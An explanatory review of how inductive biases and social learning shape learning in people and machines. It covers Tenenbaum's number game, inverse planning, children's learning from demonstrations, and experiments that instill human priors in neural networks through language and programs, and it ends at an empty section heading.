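# Human-like inductive biases and social learning in machines that learn from people

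## What a learner must assume, and what it can get from other people

People often learn a new word, a game or the use of a tool from a handful of examples. Cognitive scientists say this is mainly because people start with useful assumptions about the world and reason about the minds of those who teach them. Computer scientists have tried to build both into machines, partly to make them learn faster and partly in the hope that machines that learn as people do will be better at learning what people want. Their experiments range from simple grid worlds to Minecraft and large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text), and draw on a few ideas from statistics and psychology.

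### Why examples are never enough

The same examples can fit many different rules. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to work out which whole numbers up to 100 a hidden computer program would accept. On one trial, they were told that it accepted 16, 8, 2 and 64. These numbers fit "powers of two" and "even numbers", as well as stranger rules such as "powers of two, except 4 and 32". The first two rules give different answers for 10, and nothing in the four examples settles which answer is right. Yet the participants followed the plain powers of two, rating nearly every test number as almost certainly in or almost certainly out.

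An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these rules when all of them fit the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. The term isn't a criticism, because learners need such a bias to generalise. Mitchell proved that a learner without one can do no better than memorise, as Ting (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*. The number game shows why. Of all the possible sets of numbers that contain 16, 8, 2 and 64, exactly half also contain 10, so a learner that treats every set alike has no grounds for guessing whether 10 belongs.

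Machines have such biases even if no one thinks about them. Ting contrasts two kinds of neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions of numerical connections. In a fully connected network, any part of the input can influence any part of the output. This imposes almost no structure, so the network needs a lot of training data. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an edge can be recognized the same way wherever it appears.

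When a learner's bias takes the form of probabilities over hypotheses before it has seen any data, statisticians call it a prior. Bayes' rule describes how to combine the prior with evidence. Take each hypothesis, multiply its prior by its likelihood (the probability of seeing these data if the hypothesis were true), and divide by the total over all hypotheses so that the results add up to one. With h for a hypothesis and D for the data:

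P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ (P(D | h′) × P(h′))

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers. The result, P(h | D), is the posterior, which is how strongly the learner should believe h after seeing the data.

For the likelihood, Tenenbaum assumed that the examples are random draws from the numbers the rule allows. Six numbers up to 100 are powers of two and fifty are even. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model, calculates that the four examples have probability (1/6)⁴, or about 0.00077, under "powers of two" and (1/50)⁴, or 0.00000016, under "even numbers". The examples are therefore roughly 4,800 times as probable under "powers of two". Drawing four powers of two from the fifty even numbers would be a suspicious coincidence, which explains why people drop "even numbers" so fast.

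But the same arithmetic favours the silly rule. "Powers of two, except 4 and 32" allows only four numbers, so the examples have probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.0039, five times higher than under the plain rule. Only the prior can lead a learner to reject it. Suppose a learner considers just these two rules. If it starts out thinking them equally likely, it ends up 83% sure of the rule with the exceptions, and gives 32 a 17% chance of belonging. If it starts out 99% sure that rules don't have arbitrary exceptions, it ends up 95% sure of the plain rule from the same examples, and gives 32 a 95% chance. With only four examples, the prior determines which rule the learner favours. More data would eventually help, because a single 4 or 32 among the examples would eliminate the rule with the exceptions.

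Tenenbaum's full model matched people's judgments closely across the trials (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). A version that ignored the sizes of the rules reached 0.74, and one that always picked the smallest fitting rule reached 0.47. The experiment was small, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses the model could consider, so it is better evidence that people behave as if they had a prior than of where that prior comes from.

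Some of what a learner assumes may come from experience. In *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone opens several bags of marbles and finds that each holds only black or only white marbles. After drawing one black marble from a new bag, that person will expect the rest to be black too. They have learned that bags tend to be uniform in colour, which constrains their future learning. A hierarchical Bayesian model can learn constraints of this kind by inferring the prior itself, but the modeller still has to supply assumptions one level up.

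### What other people add

In the number game, the likelihood depended on an assumption about where the examples came from. That assumption becomes more interesting when the examples come from a person. Social learning means learning from what other agents do, say, show or approve of, and each provides different information.

Imitation is the simplest case of learning from other people. The learner copies a sequence of actions it has watched, which teaches it how to do something but not necessarily why. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* contrasts imitation with emulation, in which the learner tries to reach the same outcome by any means. Chimpanzees can solve some problems by emulation. In the experiment behind *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, they had to add water to a tube until a peanut floated within reach. Chimpanzees that saw the actions,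 the goal and the result did no better than those that saw only the goal and the result and worked out the actions for themselves.

A learner can use a demonstration, a person's own performance of a task, for more than copying. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a demonstration as evidence of what the person wants. They represent what the person wants with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. Their central idea is that every kind of behaviour is a choice from a set of options, so what someone did is informative because of what they could have done instead.

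Their example is a robot that has to cross a grid with a rug in it. A single demonstration of a path around the rug to the goal rules out every reward function on which the rug is a good place to be, dirt on the rug is desirable or the goal is worth avoiding. In a correction, the robot is already on its way and the person nudges its path off the rug. The nudge gives the same information about the rug but none about the goal, because every path the person could have pushed the robot onto ends at the goal.

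An instruction such as "avoid the rug" can single out the one thing that matters if the learner knows what the words mean. Even then, the literal meaning often doesn't convey everything the speaker wants. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so, and that a robot can infer this by considering what else the person could have said.

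Approval and disapproval carry the least detail, because they indicate how well the learner did but not what would have been better. They are also harder to interpret than they seem. People tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so praise for a clumsy first attempt doesn't mean the attempt was good.

No single form of teaching is best for everything. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared human teachers who demonstrated with teachers who typed messages, and varied whether teacher and learner could see the same things. Demonstration was robust, but language was more precise when it worked. Teachers who typed named the most valuable objects right away and mentioned the worthless ones late or never. Simulated agents showed a similar trade-off in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), learning easy tasks better from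 demonstrations and hard ones better from language. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, when it knew little, and comparisons between two paths became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

A machine can turn all of these forms into a reward function, at least under ideal conditions. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used a computer to generate six kinds of feedback, including ratings, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions, and trained agents on each kind in ten simulated environments. In three environments, some kinds of feedback were enough to match an expert. In others, such as a simulated swimmer, the agents did much worse than agents with access to the true rewards. Descriptions generally did best. But the computer calculated the feedback from the true rewards, so the experiment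 measures how much information each form can hold, not how much real people would provide.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

To learn as much as it can from other people, a learner needs some theory of mind, the ability to reason about another agent's goals, beliefs and knowledge. The standard model of how people do this is inverse planning, in which an observer assumes that the other person plans roughly rationally and works backward from their actions to their goals and beliefs. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and prefers its food, because otherwise she would have had no reason to walk the extra distance.

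Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used Bayes' rule to model how people infer goals from movements. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three lettered goals and, at 99 different stopping points, rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, because the gap would have been a shortcut to B. The predictions of the best inverse-planning model, which allowed the dot's goal to change occasionally, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings.

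That result is less impressive beside a crude heuristic, which correlated 0.96 by assuming that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards. The two differed mainly on the trials with a gap, where the last few steps were ambiguous and only the earlier path revealed the goal. A planning model that allowed the dot only one fixed goal correlated just 0.82. So inverse planning improved on the heuristic in a minority of cases, and only with a sensible prior over goals. This matters because full reasoning about mental states takes a lot of computation, which, as Chen and colleagues note, has led some researchers to propose that people often use less demanding strategies.

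"Roughly rationally" needs a precise meaning, and most models use the same one. A person usually picks the better action but sometimes slips, and slips are rarer when they cost more:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Researchers call this model noisy or Boltzmann rationality. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

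If a person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, then at β = 0.1 the two weights are exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0) = 1, so the person takes tea 52.5% of the time. At β = 5 the weights are 148.4 and 1, and the person takes tea 99.3% of the time. A machine can use the same model to infer a person's preference from their choice. If it initially assigns equal probability to a preference for tea and an equally strong preference for coffee, and then observes the person take tea, its probability that they prefer tea rises from 50% to 52.5% if it assumes β = 0.1, but to 99.3% if it assumes β = 5.

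The machine's human model is its assumption about how goals and beliefs produce behaviour, and this assumption can be wrong. If the person's true β is 1, then about 27% of the time they will take the drink they like less. A machine that assumes β = 5 and sees one of these slips will assign a probability of 99.3% to the wrong preference. Researchers call such a mismatch misspecification, and it can also arise when the model leaves something out. When two people bite from the same burrito, observers tend to conclude that they are close, but a standard inverse-planning model includes only their appetites and the effort of finding a knife. Chen and colleagues had to add a penalty for social discomfort to capture what people infer.

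### Two claims about machines

Value learning is a machine's inference of what people want from their behaviour, words or feedback. In its Bayesian form it is the tea example with reward functions in place of drinks. If r is a reward function and c is what the person did or said, then

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

When c is a demonstration, computer scientists call the inference inverse reinforcement learning, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its close links with inverse planning. A learner can also use evidence that nobody intended as a lesson. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path and infers that people have been avoiding the carpet, so it should too. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) cautions that there may be no true reward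 function for any of these methods to find where preferences are subjective and inconsistent, as in matters of taste.

One claim about the formula is that the machine's prior, P(r), must be like people's priors, since otherwise a few examples will lead it to conclusions that no person would have intended. Another is that the machine needs to reason about its teachers, which is the role of the human model, P(c | r). According to an account called inferential social learning, people themselves learn from and teach each other by reasoning about each other's minds instead of simply copying.

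Researchers who trust scale doubt the first claim because they expect a large enough model with enough data to learn whatever assumptions it needs. Perfors and colleagues give a more modest reason for doubt, since their models can learn some constraints that others thought were innate.

Critics of the second claim think the reasoning is unnecessary. *Social learning through associative processes*, for example, simulates animals that learn behaviour from one another through simple associations between stimuli, actions and rewards. Jeon and colleagues, who favour such reasoning, concede that a machine with a wrong model of humans may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

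## How children learn from a teacher's demonstration

Some of the best evidence that people reason about their teachers comes from preschoolers playing with a toy. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether showing a child one of the toy's functions would make the child less likely to find the others. They built the toy from coloured plastic pipes and gave it four functions that weren't obvious by looking. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button hidden inside one end of a blue tube made the tube light up, a small pad played musical notes, and mirrors inside a pair of black tubes showed children their own faces.

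### A lesson and an accident

They tested 85 children between four and six years old in a science museum. An experimenter gave 25 of them a short lesson. She said she would show the child how her toy worked, pulled the tube to make the squeak, said "This is how my toy works!" and did it again. Another 20 got the same lesson, except that she stopped right after the demonstration, saying she had forgotten to write something down. She told a third group of 20 that she had just found the toy, then set off the squeak as if by accident and repeated it with surprise. The last 20 saw no demonstration. She then invited each child to figure out how the toy worked and let them play for as long as they wanted.

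| What the child saw | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had the full lesson mostly made the toy squeak. They tried fewer kinds of action than the other children, even in the first minute of play, and found fewer of the toy's other functions. Playing time is the weakest measure because it was only slightly shorter after a lesson than after an accidental demonstration, and it didn't differ reliably between groups in a second experiment.

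The experimenter's words don't fully explain why children found fewer of the toy's other functions after an uninterrupted demonstration. "This is how my toy works!" comes close to claiming that the toy does nothing else, but the children in the interrupted group heard those words too, and they found nearly twice as many other functions. The difference was that the experimenter, having been interrupted, might have had more to show them.

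The lesson also affected what children knew at the end. In an earlier version of the experiment with 48 children (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2009), the experimenter finished by producing each effect behind a screen and asking the child to reproduce it. Children given the lesson could all make the squeak, but they could reproduce only 20% of the effects that nobody had shown them, compared with 46% after an accident and 40% with no demonstration.

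In the second 2011 experiment, 64 new children saw the experimenter make the toy squeak in one of four situations. Children she taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions out of three. The rest watched from about two metres away. They found an average of 0.75 if she taught another child, 1.00 if she played with the toy for her own enjoyment, and 1.31 if she taught the watching child's own parent.

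Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation is that a good teacher chooses what to show based on what the pupil already believes. A lesson for another preschooler is therefore also a good guide for a child who overhears it, while a lesson for an adult may leave out things the adult already knows. Alternatively, the children may have found an unfamiliar child more interesting to watch than their own parent. The researchers can't rule this out, though they point out that both groups learned the squeak equally well.

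Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, repeated parts of the study with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a new toy. Children tried 4.4 kinds of action after a full demonstration and 6.2 after an interrupted one. Children who saw the full demonstration also found fewer functions than those who had just played with the toy, although the difference was not significant in the main comparison with the other experimental groups. In a new condition, the experimenter said "This is how this toy can be played with!" only after the child had discovered the first function alone. These children explored about as much as those given no instruction.

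Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploration can work together. Their result also fits Bonawitz and colleagues' explanation of their own findings, because a child who has chosen the evidence has no reason to think the teacher would have shown something more.

### Working out why the teacher chose this example

In the number game, the learner treated the examples as random draws from the numbers the rule allowed, but a teacher doesn't choose examples at random. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes how a teacher should choose examples, which it calls pedagogical sampling, and what a learner should conclude from the choice.

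The teacher knows the right hypothesis, h, and considers each set of examples, d, that she could truthfully show. She asks how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing it, and the stronger that belief would be, the more likely she is to choose it:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors choices that increase the learner's belief. It works like β in the choice between tea and coffee, with the logarithm of the learner's resulting belief as the value of the action. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout, so the teacher makes each choice with probability proportional to that belief.

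The learner uses Bayes' rule, with the teacher's choice as the likelihood:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ (P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′))

Each equation depends on the other's answer, so they have to be solved together. One way is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would believe, then work out what a teacher who anticipated those beliefs would show, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's judgments roughly match the final result, not that people go through all these rounds in their heads.

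A toy with at most two functions is enough to show the effect. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks and that it squeaks and lights up. The child then sees someone make it squeak. If this person has revealed one of the toy's functions at random, a squeak was certain on the first hypothesis and had a probability of 1/2 on the second. The child should therefore believe that the squeak is the only function with probability

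(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

Now suppose that the person is a helpful teacher, who would show the squeak and hide the light only 5% of the time if the toy had both. The probability becomes

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The child has seen the same squeak in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the child's assumption about why the person made it.

I made the 5% an assumption, but the two equations can produce it.

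Suppose that a teacher whose toy both squeaks and lights up starts out as likely to show the squeak alone as to show both functions. A learner who sees only the squeak thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the toy has two functions, while one who sees both is certain of it. The teacher chooses between the two demonstrations in proportion to these probabilities, 1/3 and 1, so she shows the squeak alone 1/4 of the time. A learner who knows this and sees only the squeak will be 4/5 sure that there is nothing else to find. In the next round, the teacher's rate of omission falls to 1/6 and the learner's confidence rises to 6/7. After nine rounds, the teacher leaves out the light 1/20 of the time and the learner is 20/21 sure. As the rounds continue, the rate of omission approaches zero and the learner's confidence approaches certainty.

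Bonawitz and colleagues model accidents a little differently. They assume that someone who doesn't know the toy tries parts of it at random, whether or not those parts do anything. That person is equally likely to hit the squeaker whether or not the toy also has a light, so the squeak is no evidence about the light, and the child still considers a light 50% likely. On either assumption about accidents, an accident leaves the child with much more reason to explore than a lesson does.

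On the real toy, a child who was 95% sure would have been wrong, because the experimenter knew about three more functions and hid them. A knowledgeable teacher with enough time would have shown all four functions and left little to discover, so Bonawitz and colleagues don't conclude that teaching is bad for children. The drawback is greater when the teacher knows only part of the subject, and they suggest that letting children explore before the lesson may help in that case.

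### Adults in the same position

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on 73 undergraduates with a game about rectangles. Those who began as teachers saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on two points to help someone else guess where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in the rectangle's corners and outside points close to its edge, because those rule out the most alternatives. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle.

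The learners saw two marked points and drew the rectangle they thought was correct. When both points were inside the correct rectangle and a teacher had supposedly chosen them, learners tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not. With a helpful teacher, a learner can make a good guess from two points, while someone relying only on the points needs six well-placed ones to be certain of the rectangle.

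The match wasn't complete. When one point was inside and the other outside, people who had already played the teacher put the inside point near a corner, as the model predicts, but those who hadn't taught did the reverse. In a later experiment about cause and effect, people who had taught first showed all four predicted effects, while the others showed two. Shafto and colleagues suspect that imagining a teacher's reasoning is hard, and that people who have just taught can remember what they did instead. If so, the equations describe learners more accurately once they have practised teaching.

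The comparison in the rectangle game is also slightly unfair, because people who chose their own points saw different examples from people with a teacher. Another experiment, which avoids this problem, showed 84 people three lines and asked which other lengths were likely to belong to the same category. The researchers told some people that a teacher had picked the lines and others that the lines were a random sample, and used both kinds of examples with each explanation. People who thought a teacher had picked the lines generalised more narrowly, whichever kind they saw.

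### Children as judges and teachers

A learner who assumes that teachers are helpful is easy to mislead, so it matters whether children notice when a teacher is unhelpful. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds learned what a toy did and then watched a puppet demonstrate one of its functions. They rated the puppet lower if the toy had three other functions than if it had no others, although the demonstration was the same. When the puppet later taught them about a new toy, children who had seen it omit functions explored the new toy more widely.

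Younger children find this harder. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) had children rate both kinds of teacher on a scale with frowning and smiling faces. Six- and seven-year-olds told them apart whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the fully informative teacher first, though four-year-olds who had seen both could say which was better. Gweon and Asaba think the younger children have trouble thinking of what the teacher could have done instead. They compare this to how children under six often accept "the boy ate some cookies" when he ate all of them, but do better once reminded of the word "all".

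Children also adjust their own teaching to what the learner knows. In *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2018) used toys with 20 identical buttons, only three of which played music. A learner new to the toys will expect every button to work, so a teacher who presses only the three musical ones will mislead them. A learner who already knows that most of the buttons do nothing needs to see only those three. Among 184 children who watched both kinds of teacher, five- to seven-year-olds preferred the one who pressed all 20 buttons when the learner was new to the toys and the one who pressed three when the learner already knew about them. Four-year-olds had no clear preference.

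When Gweon and colleagues had another 80 children teach, five- and six-year-olds were more likely to press every button for a newcomer than for someone who knew the toys. Four-year-olds again did not distinguish between the two. But the children in the squeaky-toy experiments were four and five years old on average, and according to Gweon and Asaba even toddlers hold back from exploring after a lesson. Children therefore draw conclusions from a teacher's choices well before they can reliably criticise those choices or make similar ones themselves. They don't seem to master learning and teaching at the same time, although the equations treat the two as halves of one problem.

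### Inferential social learning and its use for machines

Inferential social learning explains these abilities together, as results of people reasoning about each other's minds both to learn and to teach. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) uses "teacher" for anyone whose behaviour a learner can learn from. According to the paper, when children copy an adult or believe what they hear, they usually do so because they have judged the adult to be knowledgeable and helpful, so copying is one possible result of their reasoning.

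They propose that machines should learn from people in the same way. In their example, a robot starts vacuuming while someone is trying to nap, and the person says "don't do that again!" A robot that takes this feedback at face value will never vacuum again, while one that considers the reason for it will wait until the person is awake or out. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations, because a person may act differently when teaching a robot a reward function than when just trying to get the job done.

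Much of their proposal concerns training data. People who label pictures for computer scientists usually get little context, so their labels contain little of what a person normally puts into a description. Someone might call a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge "bridge" for a small child and "San Francisco" for a tourist. Gweon and colleagues want data that include more of these differences in purpose and audience. They also want systems that learn from human ratings to take into account who is rating and by what standard. A rater could then teach more with a few chosen best and worst examples, and the system could give less weight to unreliable raters. They say the chatbot Tay failed to account for why people were saying things to it. Its makers withdrew it almost immediately because of what it had learned from people online.

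Gweon and colleagues support this proposal mainly with experiments on people. They acknowledge that machines don't automatically share human concepts, which complicates teaching both when people teach machines and when machines teach people. Someone who assumes that a robot knows about dud buttons will press three and stop, but a robot that doesn't know about them may conclude that all 20 play music. They therefore call for research on what people think machines know.

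A machine that treats every action as a lesson will make the opposite mistake and infer too much from what people leave out. In the example of the toy with two functions, it would watch someone who was only playing and be 95% sure that there was nothing more to find, when the evidence supported only 50% or 67%. Children in the experiments avoided this mistake by noticing accidents and interruptions, and a machine would need some way to do the same.

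### Whether children are born ready to learn from teachers

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think that evolution prepared children to learn from teaching. According to their theory of natural pedagogy, infants take signals such as eye contact, pointing and the sing-song voice adults use with babies to mean that someone is about to teach them something. Infants then expect the lesson to apply beyond the present moment, to a whole kind of object or to how people generally do things. This would help them learn customs and tools whose workings they can't see for themselves.

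One experiment in favour of the theory of natural pedagogy uses a classic mistake that ten-month-old babies make. After an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one container, then hides it in a second in full view, the babies keep reaching for the first. Shafto and colleagues describe a version by Topál and others in which babies made this mistake much less often if the adult didn't call their name or look back and forth between them and the container. Supporters of the theory say that these signals had taught the babies that toys belong in the first container. Zsoldos and Király report a similar pattern in older children, who are more likely to copy an adult who turns on a lamp with her head if she communicates with them while doing it. Otherwise, they tend to turn on the lamp without copying her method.

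Shafto and colleagues see natural pedagogy as compatible with their model. The expectation that lessons are about general facts is a prior, and the expectation that teachers choose helpful examples belongs in the likelihood, so Bayes' rule can use both. But Bonawitz and colleagues found that signals such as eye contact were neither necessary nor sufficient to make preschoolers explore less. Children who had plenty of eye contact still explored when the lesson broke off, and children who overheard a lesson for another child explored less even though the teacher directed no signals at them. Bonawitz and colleagues add that natural pedagogy is mainly a theory about infants, who may start by relying on the signals and learn the rest by preschool.

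Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, doubts that evolution provided anything so specific. In *Born Pupils?* (2016) and the book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children inherit powerful general ways of learning, an interest in faces and voices, and a liking for company, and that they acquire much of their skill at social learning from the people around them. She compares this skill to reading, which depends on specialised mental skills that nobody thinks we evolved to have. On this view, eye contact and a sing-song voice may simply hold a baby's attention, so the baby learns more about whatever comes next. That could also explain the mistake with the containers, because the adult's voice and gaze would make the first container more memorable.

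Csibra and Gergely reply to such doubts that people in every culture teach by communicating, while no other animal is known to do so. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* supports part of this with recordings of two- and three-year-olds using natural pedagogy with babies, though it also describes teaching as rare after early childhood. Gweon and Asaba point out that even children in cultures with little explicit teaching explore a toy less after a demonstration. These findings make it unlikely that the inference depends on going to school. They are less of a problem for Heyes than they may seem, since all these children grew up among people who talked to them and showed them things, and a skill can be universal because everyone has the chance to learn it.

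Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, gives a different argument for an inherited bias. Dog puppies follow human pointing better than wolf puppies of a similar age, which suggests that selection can make an animal responsive to human signals. Kumar believes that evolution did something like this to people, and compares the result to instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on many pairs of instructions and good responses so that it can follow new instructions. The comparison doesn't settle where the human bias comes from. If anything, it fits Heyes's view of children better, because instruction tuning shows that a general learner can acquire such a bias from examples.

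The two theories have different implications for designing a machine. If Csibra and Gergely are right about children, and machines need what children need, a designer should build in a way to recognise teaching and a prior that lessons are about general facts. If Heyes is right, it may be enough to build a good general learner that attends to people and give it the right kind of social experience. Inferential social learning is compatible with either theory. The machine needs a model of how teachers choose what to show, but a designer could write that model by hand, as Shafto and colleagues did for rectangles, or the machine could learn it from enough examples of teaching.

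## Giving a neural network human priors through language and programs

Designers also have to choose whether to build general knowledge of the world into a machine or let the machine learn it. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made an influential case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines need such knowledge to learn from as few examples as people do.

One of the paper's examples is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN played it for the equivalent of 924 hours, learning from the pixels on the screen and the score. It reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. An improved version eventually reached 83%, but after two hours of play it was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors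 watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes. The networks are now a decade old, but they are a useful example because they started with almost no assumptions beyond those in a convolutional network.

Lake and colleagues think people learn Frostbite faster partly because they already understand objects and agents. By two months, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to vanish or pass through each other. Infants also expect agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. Someone with these expectations who watches an expert steer around the birds in the game can infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life to one.

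They also propose three ingredients that make learning faster. Composition means building new ideas from familiar parts, as when someone sees an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform and handlebars. Causal models represent how things come about, so a person can treat a new letter as a series of pen strokes and both recognise and write it. Learning to learn means using earlier tasks to master new ones faster. A program that combined all three learned to classify new handwritten characters from a single example as well as people. All five kinds of knowledge act as inductive biases, so a learner with them should need fewer examples.

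A reviewer objected that comparing people with DQN is unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was another way of putting their point. They took no position on whether the prior knowledge is innate, but argued that a learner needs it by the time the new task begins.

Meta-learning is one way to supply the earlier experience. Researchers train a network on many related tasks so that it learns new tasks of the same kind quickly. The network adapts to what it has just seen within each task, and training across tasks adjusts its connections so that it adapts better next time. Opening several of the bags of marbles similarly taught someone what to expect from the next. But related tasks share many regularities, and a network may pick up ones that people wouldn't use.

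### Patterns that people find simple

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, studied this problem with four-by-four boards in which each tile was red or white. To find out which of the 65,536 possible boards people expect, they first showed 272 people boards with one tile covered and asked what colour it should be if the board followed "a very simple rule". The next person saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile covered. The researchers ran 100 of these chains, each starting with a random board and going through all 16 tiles 15 times.

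The procedure is a version of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that draws whole patterns from a distribution by repeatedly redrawing one part given the rest. If people answer according to a shared prior, each board will eventually appear about as often as that prior implies. Because the instructions asked for a simple rule, the chains measured which patterns people consider simple, which may differ from the patterns they expect in everyday life.

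Kumar and colleagues then made control boards with similar statistics. They trained a small network to predict the covered tile on the human boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then used its predictions in place of people's answers to fill in new boards from random starting points. The control boards had an average of 7.4 red tiles and the human boards 8.4, a difference that wasn't significant. But the random starting boards were unlike the ones the network had trained on, so its biases influenced how it filled them in.

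Both kinds of board became levels of a game in which the player starts with one red tile showing and has to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible. The agent was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Training changed its connections over a million games, while its memory let it adapt to the tiles it had uncovered in the current game. Although this agent trained only on human boards, it did better on the control boards, whereas people did better on the human boards. Training on tasks that came from people was therefore not enough to make the agent play like a person.

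### Predicting descriptions and programs

To make the agent more human-like, the researchers gave it something else to learn. They asked people to describe 500 of the human boards in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them, and collected 9 to 12 descriptions of each. A language model converted every description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. During training, the agent had to predict these numbers as well as play the game:

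loss = game loss + c × prediction error

The agent is trained to minimize the loss. The game loss falls as the agent plays better. The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers, and c sets how much that error counts. The descriptions served only as prediction targets during training, so the agent didn't need them during testing.

Other agents had different targets. One predicted embeddings of artificial descriptions that listed the row and column of every red tile. Two used DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, which here drew the boards with a pen that can move, turn and lift. One version of DreamCoder had only the basic commands, while the other could turn sequences it often reused into new commands. Both agents predicted the internal representations of a network that DreamCoder uses to guess which program will draw a board.

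| What the agent also predicted | Boards on which it did better | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control | < 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No clear difference | 0.252 |
| Lists of red tiles | Control | 0.0016 |
| Human descriptions | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Programs with basic commands | No clear difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with saved commands | Human | < 0.0001 |

The agent that predicted human descriptions did better than the original agent on human boards (p < 0.0001) and worse on control boards (p = 0.021). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference, so it measures the reliability of a difference rather than its size. If the extra training had made the agent a more capable player overall, it should have improved on both kinds of board. The human bias helped with patterns that people find simple and hurt the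 agent's performance on others.

Kumar and colleagues explain the results by description length, the amount of information it takes to specify something in a given vocabulary. A person can say "a U shape", while a list of coordinates needs a row and a column for every tile. Description length is closely related to priors. If L(h) is the length of hypothesis h in bits, a common way to express a preference for simplicity is

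P(h) ∝ 2^(−L(h))

Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. A learner with this prior would give "powers of two, except 4 and 32" a lower probability than "powers of two" because the exception takes extra bits to state. But the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a word for U shapes, such shapes have short descriptions and therefore high prior probability. The words people use carry information about which patterns they find natural, and a network that learns to predict people's descriptions may learn some of that information.

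The programs support this explanation. When DreamCoder could save commands, such as one that drew a U, boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs. With only the basic commands, the correlation was not significant, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034). The experiment with descriptions is less conclusive alone, because a language model trained on ordinary text may represent lists of coordinates poorly. Comparing the two kinds of program avoids that problem, and the agent again became more human-like with the more compact kind.

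### Distilling a prior from a Bayesian model

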